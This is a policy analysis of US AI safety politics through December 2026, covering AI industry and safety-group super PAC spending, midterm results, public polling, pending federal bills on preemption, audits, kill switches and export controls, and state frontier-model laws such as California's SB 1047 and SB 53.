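| Businesses that use AI | Price, reliability, and who pays when a model fails | Employees and customers in every district | Likely to want liability to fall on developers |
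| Safety groups | A lower risk of catastrophe | Expertise and, recently, large donations | Back mandatory safeguards |
| Unions | Jobs and working conditions | Members and votes | Likely to back safety rules that come with job protections |
| Child-safety groups | Harm to minors | Public sympathy | Likely to back liability and incident reporting |
| Opponents of data centres | The local effects of construction | Local votes and ballot measures | Fight buildings more than models |
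| The public | Safety, jobs and prices | Votes, but limited attention | Backs mandatory standards in surveys |

The entries marked "likely" follow from each group's stake, and an analyst would have to check them for any particular bill. For example, a chip maker might accept published safety frameworks, which cost it nothing, but fight export controls as hard as it can.

The same safety rule can raise one company's costs and put an open-weight developer out of business. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, frequently at little expense. A duty to watch for dangerous requests would mean extra staff for a company that runs its model on its own computers, but it could stop an open-weight developer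 from releasing its model.

### Why the industry is split

Companies respond differently to safety rules partly because the rules would affect them differently. A developer that already tests its models and publishes the results would lose little from a law requiring everyone to do so. An investor with stakes in dozens of start-ups also has to consider the effect on companies that are small today. Ball warns that as the technology improves, a law covering models above a fixed technical threshold would come to cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply.

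Commercial rivalry matters too. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the technology industry's political spending, said the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic gave a different reason when it announced its gift in February, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to more regulation (WYSU, 2026).

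These motives are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a company that fears its own technology and one that wants to burden its competitors could support the same bill. A better test is whether the company supports a rule that would cost it more than its rivals.

The two sides' positions on a national AI law are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, favours a single national standard that overrides state laws. The nonprofit that Anthropic funded opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", a position compatible with a national law that is strong enough. Much of the dispute is therefore about how strict that law should be.

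The split has also moved the politics of AI safety rules some way from what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics towards interest group politics, because the rules now have a wealthy company and a well-funded campaign behind them.

### Two election networks

Both networks consist mainly of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). It spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. Common Dreams reports that the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, has opposed state rules and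 urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to override them, although the network says it supports rules that protect children and privacy.

Public First followed a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It also has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, the associated nonprofit, on condition that it not be used on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy work, other donors can put more of their money into campaigns.

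Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake built up a very large fund and used it to punish a few candidates who wanted stricter rules and to support friendly candidates in both parties. It did not need to fight every race, because much of its influence came from politicians' fear that it might spend against them.

### Why the totals differ

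Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from under $30 million to "hundreds of millions", mostly because the sources counted different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over $140 million | What Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April they had raised |
| Over $80 million | What Public First Action said in June it had raised |
| $107 million | What AI super PACs had raised by mid-August |
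| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate races, in White's tracker |
| $72.3 million | The same spending, in a tracker by the publication Transformer |
| $28–29 million | The part spent by groups that want fewer rules |
| $250 million | Spending on federal races by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

The networks announced the first two figures themselves, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Both figures include organisations that are not super PACs. The third figure comes from *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026), which draws on White's tracker. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives the $79 million figure, and *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*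 (Gil, 2026) reports it alongside Transformer's lower figure.

The two trackers probably classify some groups differently. For example, one super PAC gets its money from a cryptocurrency billionaire but concentrates on AI regulation. Adding up committees' receipts can also count money twice. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future transferred $10 million to each of its two party arms in the second quarter of 2026. The same $20 million therefore appeared as income for both Leading the Future and its arms.

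The "hundreds of millions" include money for state politics. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta put $45 million into a super PAC to fight state AI bills and $65 million into two more that support candidates. State campaigns, the nonprofit's advertising and running costs may also explain why Leading the Future raised so much more than it spent on federal candidates. It had just over $20 million left after the election, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

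In federal races, the groups that wanted fewer rules were probably outspent. They account for about $28 million of Transformer's $72.3 million, and most of the other $44 million seems to have come from groups that want stronger rules. This doesn't fit a simple reading of Olson's theory, which predicts that the side with diffuse benefits will struggle to raise money. But a few wealthy donors can pay for a campaign that benefits everyone, and one of the best-known supporters of the campaign for stronger rules is itself an AI company.

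These sums are small compared with the rest of American campaign finance. The $79 million is about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). These totals exclude lobbying, which companies can also use to reach legislators after the election.

### The Bores primary

The two networks' biggest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Sataua. Sledge puts the combined figure a little lower, at $21.3 million. Outside spending from all groups passed $40 million, and the race became the most expensive House primary of the year.

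Leading the Future spent $8.1 million and Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and is likely to support regulation too. Public First's side had roughly twice as much money as Leading the Future's and still lost, so it is difficult to say that spending decided the result.

The network may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about winning the seat. An observer interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that such campaigns are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". If a legislator in another state reads about the race and decides not to introduce a bill, the spending has succeeded in a way that election results don't show.

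But the threat has limits. At $8.1 million a race, the $28 million that the industry's side spent on federal elections would have paid for only three such campaigns. The attack also helped the other side raise money. Public First Action said it received $20 million in the ten days around the primary, which its organisers credited to a backlash against attacks on candidates who favour regulation.

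The race also distorts national figures. White found that AI super PACs spent $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans, but the Democratic total includes both sides' spending on Bores, which went into a contest between Democrats. Without that spending, the two parties' totals are almost equal.

### The November results

After June the networks became cautious. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October, just 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White's figure for AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races is much higher, at nearly three-quarters, because it includes close primaries and the much larger cryptocurrency groups.

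The table shows seven races in which AI groups spent money. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from American Mission and a pro-data-centre group | Lost to a Democrat |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Lost to a Democrat |
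| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from a pro-regulation group | Lost to a Democrat |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Democrat won |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Lost to a Democrat |
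| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Lost to a Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Beat an independent |

The table does not support Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. A Democrat won each of the first six races, regardless of which network had spent money there, and no Democrat ran in the seventh. Among these races, the two networks backed opposing candidates only in Florida, where Leading the Future's candidate won.

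Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats took both chambers of Congress. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Graham lost by 4.4 points, so a national swing of that size could alone explain her defeat.

AI money may still have hurt her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, used the donor's support to nickname her "Data Center Darline". The month before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

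High win rates are as misleading as the defeats. In a count that CNBC published after the Bores primary, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had already won their primaries, and only one had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Two networks with opposing aims can both have such records if they mostly back favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The development programme in the Philippines had a flattering record for a similar reason, since it dropped reforms that stalled.

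The elections therefore show that large sums cannot reliably save a candidate in a bad year for the party, though a losing candidate might have done even worse without the money. To measure the money's influence, an analyst would compare how legislators voted on AI bills before and after a network spent in their races or in neighbouring ones.

The winning candidates also received little guidance from voters about AI. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad from Think Big praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate elected on such messages may owe the donors something but has no mandate from voters to weaken or strengthen AI rules.

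### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies can also gain from regulation that appears to hurt them. The economist Bruce Yandle called this idea "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the legal shops were closed.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private forms of governance, applies the "Baptists and bootleggers" idea to AI, with safety groups as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. On this account, leading developers face intense competition. Five or six companies have held the lead at different times, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Strict rules, the institute argues, would slow the challengers down. Public fear of AI makes such rules respectable, and legislators who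 lack technical knowledge have to rely on the companies when writing them.

Whether a safety law protects incumbents depends partly on how it is drafted, because compliance can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. If the law exempted every company with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company would pay nothing, and no covered company would pay more than 1% of its revenue.

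The theory that strict regulation protects incumbents from competition explains only some of the industry's behaviour. It fits Anthropic's support for stronger rules and the opposition of Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm invests in challengers. But many incumbents are fighting such rules, and OpenAI's president and Meta are spending tens of millions of dollars to resist them, which would be odd if the rules protected OpenAI and Meta from competition.

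But this reply only addresses the claim that safety rules are a disguised barrier to competitors. Regulatory capture can also mean that an industry obtains weak rules. A national standard that required little and overrode stricter state laws would suit most large developers. R Street Institute itself accepts that companies may enter the debate to prevent more expensive rules.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. They looked for one route to capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

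Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after adjusting for comment length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are an unlikely means of regulatory capture. However, their study measures what people sent to regulators, so it does not show whom the regulators listened to, and it cannot cover private meetings, which leave no comments to analyse. Earlier research they review, on federal rules in general, found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on the final text.

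Some proposals openly try to use companies' self-interest. Ball suggests that governments authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Unlike a simple mandate, this gives developers a reason to support oversight. But developers choose their certifier and may prefer a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, and R Street expects careless certifiers to lose credibility and customers. This pressure works well when failures are frequent and visible, but it is much less reassuring for rare catastrophes, because a lenient certifier might look as good as a strict one for years.

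### What the public wants

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group. Most questions offered a choice between two approaches.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
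| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |

The proposed ban would temporarily bar AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Support for it is either 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative, so a campaigner who quotes only one of these numbers is misleading people.

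Wording probably raised some of the other figures. The "standards" option mentioned preventing AI from creating biological weapons or evading human control, while "no regulation" left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few politicians publicly defend the second position. The real dispute is closer to whether review should be required or voluntary, and whether government or companies should lead on standards. Support for the stricter option is lower on those questions, but still above 60%.

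The highest figure in the survey is the 86% who want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The institute asked people whether they agreed, without offering an alternative or saying how the switch would work. Almost anyone can agree to that, so the figure is little evidence of whether they would accept slower progress or higher prices in return.

Only 16% of respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Overriding state laws before passing national rules therefore has little public support, but many people might accept a national law that later replaced state laws.

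Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on most questions. The largest gap was on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. Many of the smaller differences between the parties could be due to chance, because the margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample and would be around seven for the subsample of about 339 Republicans. The percentages are also approximate because the respondents came from online panels that people choose to join.

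### Why majorities don't get their law

A legislator cares less about how many people support a rule than about how many would change their vote because of it. In the survey, 65% favoured required review and 22% preferred a voluntary process. If one in a hundred supporters and four in a hundred opponents switched candidates over the issue, backing the rule would gain a legislator 0.65% of the electorate and lose 0.88%. If two in a hundred supporters switched instead, the gain would be 1.3% and would exceed the loss, without anyone having changed their mind about the rule's merits.

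These shares are invented, but the evidence suggests that few people voted on AI alone in 2026. Midway through the primaries, Axios reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on the issue. The institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political question, but a voter can expect that and still care more about other issues, such as rent.

General support also hides disagreement over details. Voters who want "mandatory standards" may disagree about who should write them, which companies they should cover or what the penalty should be. An opponent can endorse the principle and still fight each bill over its definitions, while supporters have to agree on one text that every veto player will accept.

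Data centres are an exception to this pattern, partly because they are local and visible, and in some places people could vote on them directly. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Opponents had already organised in these places, so the result overstates hostility across the country. Still, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building them locally.

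Safety campaigners may hope to win support from opponents of data centres, but the two groups' aims do not fully match. In the institute's survey, 57% preferred a ban on local data centres to centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a centre whose AI systems had to meet safety standards and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated centre. Some opponents could therefore see a strong AI safety law as a threat to their campaign, because it would make data centres easier to accept.

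## Which AI safety measures could become US federal law?

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on the safety practices of frontier developers, although most voters want mandatory standards and members of both parties have written bills. The measures with the best chance over the next two years are tighter controls on chip exports, which Congress can add to its annual defence bill, and federal versions of duties that large developers already have under state law. Mandatory approval before release, new liability and outright bans are much less likely, mainly because the president can veto them.

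### Who can stop a bill

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control on 3 January 2027. The table lists the veto players in the order a bill reaches them.

| Veto player | December 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | Republican chairs, including Ted Cruz at Senate Commerce | Democratic chairs; Maria Cantwell is now the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce |
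| Party leaders | Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans | Democrats; Hakeem Jeffries now leads the party in the House |
| House majority | Republican | Democratic |
| 60 votes in the Senate | Republicans need Democrats | Democrats need Republicans |
| President | Donald Trump | Trump, until January 2029 |
| Two-thirds of each chamber, to override a veto | Needs many votes from both parties | Still needs many Republicans |
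| Courts | Can strike down a law or an executive action | No change |

Party leaders, who decide which bills get a vote, have been a bigger obstacle than committees. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Johnson said that AI companies could "self-regulate" and did not need the government to slow them down (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess that ran past the election. In the Senate, Thune was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any AI bill to be ready for a vote.

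The change of control removes these obstacles. A united Democratic majority can pass a bill without Republican votes in the House, but not in the Senate. With 53 seats, for example, Democrats would need seven Republican senators to end a filibuster and 14 to override a veto. They could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, but this would achieve little on AI while Trump could still veto their bills.

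Trump's position is unclear. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, contrasts these remarks with the new cooperation between the parties in Congress. But two weeks after making them, Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with six companies, which acknowledges that Congress might eventually write its terms into law. He may object less to oversight he controls than to rules Congress imposes on him.

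A Trump veto would be difficult to override. In his first term he vetoed ten bills, and Congress overrode him once, on the defence bill for 2021. Republicans in Congress would have to care more about an AI rule than about avoiding a public break with a president from their own party.

The courts also affect how Congress should write a bill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that judges have recently been sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws. An early draft of one bill would have let a federal agency fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but did not make clear whether the developer had to fix the problems the auditor found. If the agency tried to close that gap with its own regulation, a developer could challenge the regulation in court.

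Any bill that has not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January. The proposals members published in early December are therefore mostly opening positions for negotiations in the next Congress.

### Why Congress keeps rejecting preemption

Many AI companies and investors want preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Their allies in Washington have tried to get it at least four times since 2025, and each attempt has failed at a different point.

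In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Bullock describes this moratorium as replacing state laws with "essentially nothing". Opponents could not filibuster the bill, because budget bills of this type need only a simple majority in the Senate, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect laws on children's safety and on the use of musicians' voices. The vote exaggerates the strength of the opposition, since even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

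House Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. They dropped the provision in December 2025 after members of both parties objected.

Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that enforced them. No veto player in Congress could stop the order, but it could not overturn state laws, which only a court or Congress can do. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, made the same point at the time.

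In March 2026 the White House therefore asked Congress to limit state regulation of AI. Under the proposal, described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but could not regulate how companies develop AI.

The most serious attempt at a compromise came on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte wanted preemption and Trahan wanted federal oversight. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to:

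- publish and follow a safety framework;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger;
- hire a federally licensed auditor;
- pay fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the transparency rules.

In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

Bullock calls the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, called preemption a "generational mistake" and had run advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose it. A House Democratic commission on AI also criticised the draft. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports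 that some companies opposed the draft and many observers doubted it would leave committee.

Much of the disagreement was about which state laws the draft would preempt. Bullock believes most safety groups would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had replaced only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But it covered any state law "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase no court has interpreted. Trahan's own office acknowledged that the draft would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content.

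Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with Trahan as a cosponsor. It kept the three years of preemption, and the House did not vote on it before the election. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that they would accept only a federal minimum that states could exceed.

By December Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The new version suits more Democrats, many of whom did not support the earlier one, but it has lost the bill's most important Republican. Obernolte, who sponsored the earlier version, has not joined the new one, although he and Trahan are still talking.

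That exchange will probably decide whether a federal law passes. From January, Democrats can pass a bill without preemption in the House, but Senate Republicans and Trump will have little reason to accept it unless they get something in return. The obvious offer is Bullock's narrow version of preemption, in which a federal law would replace the state frontier laws it closely resembles and leave other state laws in place. Cantwell has left some room for this, since she objects to preemption if the federal standard is too weak. But Democrats who have just won an election may see no need to concede anything. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Congress could produce a federal standard but expect the patchwork of state laws to continue.

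### The bills now on offer

| Bill | Sponsors | What developers would have to do | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Undergo assessment by independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Admit government evaluators, meet safety standards, and pay for certain harms their models cause | Block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |
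| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) and Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Stop building superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Pause advanced development through a new department |

The first three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable, and calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Under that act, evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and developers would be liable when a model took unintended actions against outsiders. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which would in effect let it ban companies from fully automating that research.

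The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of these three with a Republican sponsor. Maloy supports it partly because it leaves room for states, including her own state of Utah, to set safeguards, as she said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Some Republicans do oppose preemption, but support from one House member falls far short of the Republican votes the bill would need in the Senate.

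Even if the bill passed, it could do little at first, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends. The commerce secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but Bullock wrote in July that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

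The Sanders–Casar bill faces the most opposition. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that it would criminalise AI systems that already exist. The bill would threaten the main business of every frontier developer, and Trump and Johnson have both rejected any halt to development, arguing that China would gain.

Narrower bills may get further in Congress because they provoke less opposition. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models for risks such as loss of control. Hawley presents this as putting "a little more process" around work the administration already does, which gives Trump less reason to object. Another bipartisan bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). Open-weight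 developers would probably resist this bill, since they cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

Companies are also drafting bills. In October, *Politico* published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. The text Anthropic proposes is better evidence of its position on a specific bill than the campaigns it funds.

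### Defence bills and chip exports

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, and few members want to vote against it. A sponsor who adds an AI measure to this bill does not need to find floor time or 60 Senate votes for the measure alone. The bill can also become law despite a president's opposition. When Trump vetoed the defence bill for 2021, the House voted 322 to 87 to override him, and the Senate voted 81 to 13.

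The obstacle is the private negotiation over the final text. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against the provision, and the White House opposed it. The negotiators left it out of the final bill, along with the preemption of state AI laws. Safety campaigners and AI companies each lost a measure they wanted, because the negotiators had little reason to endanger a popular bill over a provision with determined opponents.

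The president can impose export controls without a new law, because existing law already gives the president wide powers over sales abroad. But a later president can lift those controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration scrapped it that May. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. If Congress set a limit by statute, a president would find it much harder to undo.

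Nvidia's position in Congress has since weakened. In early December 2026, members of both parties attacked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. Hashim and colleagues expect more hearings and subpoenas when Democrats take over.

That gives supporters of export controls a good opportunity in the defence bills of 2027 and 2028. The Senate already had the votes for tighter controls in 2025, and the provision's main corporate opponent is now easier to ignore. Trump is still opposed, but he would have to veto military funding plans to block the controls. A requirement to track where chips end up would probably be easier to pass than a ban on sales, because it responds directly to the scandal and doesn't restrict lawful trade.

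### What the president can do alone

In spring 2026 the White House was about to issue an order creating a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models for up to 90 days before release. It invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it. According to a newsletter article, *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump the night before, and his adviser David Sacks told officials that the order was unnecessary. OpenAI had supported the order.

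No established news organisation has confirmed the account of these conversations. Trump said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. His statement is consistent with the newsletter's account, but he could also have changed his mind without any calls.

If the calls did stop the order, the effect was short-lived. In early June, Trump signed an order for voluntary reviews of new frontier models, with the National Security Agency leading tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The companies may have won a delay or better terms, but they did not keep the government out of model testing.

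Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration went much further and used export control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He calls it a de facto licensing system, created without new legislation or a fair process for the company. An analyst who considered only votes in Congress would have thought such a strong intervention impossible that month.

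The administration has otherwise relied on agreements. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

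The accord could help or hinder legislation. Companies that already pay auditors have less to lose from a law requiring audits, and such a law would also bind competitors that did not sign. But opponents can point to the accord as proof that a law is unnecessary. Much will depend on whether the companies meet their deadlines. A missed deadline would give Democratic committee chairs an easy subject for a hearing.

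Agencies can also make their own agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies submit voluntarily, but it has no power to require companies to submit them.

The government has slightly more leverage through procurement because it can refuse to buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of accuracy and political neutrality. A president could require safety tests in the same way. Such a requirement would apply only to companies that want federal contracts, but most frontier developers do.

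All these methods are quick to adopt and easy to reverse. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, before any model had reached the reporting threshold.

### A ranking of the measures

The odds below are rough judgements of how likely each measure is to become a binding federal statute before the next Congress ends in January 2029. They assume that Trump remains president, the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule, there is no AI disaster far worse than the incidents of 2026, and Democrats will consider a narrow form of preemption.

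| Measure | Rough odds | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip export controls | 50% | The defence bill offers a route, and both parties are angry with Nvidia |
| Incident reporting and published safety frameworks | 40% | Large developers already do both under state law |
| Independent audits | 30% | Six companies have promised them, but the parties disagree about who should set the standards |
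| Approval before release | 10% | Trump has acted this way himself but resists giving Congress control |
| New liability for developers | 5% | Most developers would fight it, and it has little Republican support |
| Limits or bans on development | Under 3% | Trump, Republican leaders and the industry all oppose them |

The 40% estimate for reporting and frameworks is the rounded product of three probabilities. The House has perhaps an 85% chance of passing a suitable bill. A bill that passes the House has about a 60% chance in the Senate, and one that passes both has about a 75% chance of getting past Trump, who could claim credit for turning his accord into law. The product is 38%. If Democrats refused any preemption, the Senate probability might fall to 30%, which would halve the overall chance to about 19%.

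One bill could include reporting, frameworks and audits, so their odds of becoming law are linked. The odds of mandatory approval before release could change fastest. Senior officials were already considering mandatory licensing before the Fable 5 episode, so another dangerous model might lead Trump to ask Congress for the power he improvised in June. Republicans who would block a Democratic licensing bill might well vote for one that Trump requested.

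## Why have US states passed laws that Congress has not?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier developers, mainly because fewer people can block a bill there than in Congress. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. None forbids a company to release a dangerous model. The legislatures of California and New York both passed bills that would have done so, but the governors objected.

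### Two California bills

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's bills. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. The table draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analyses, *SB 1047* (2024) and *SB 53* (2025). The votes come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

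| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with full duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duty | Test for severe harms, add safeguards, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise the risk assessments for each new model |
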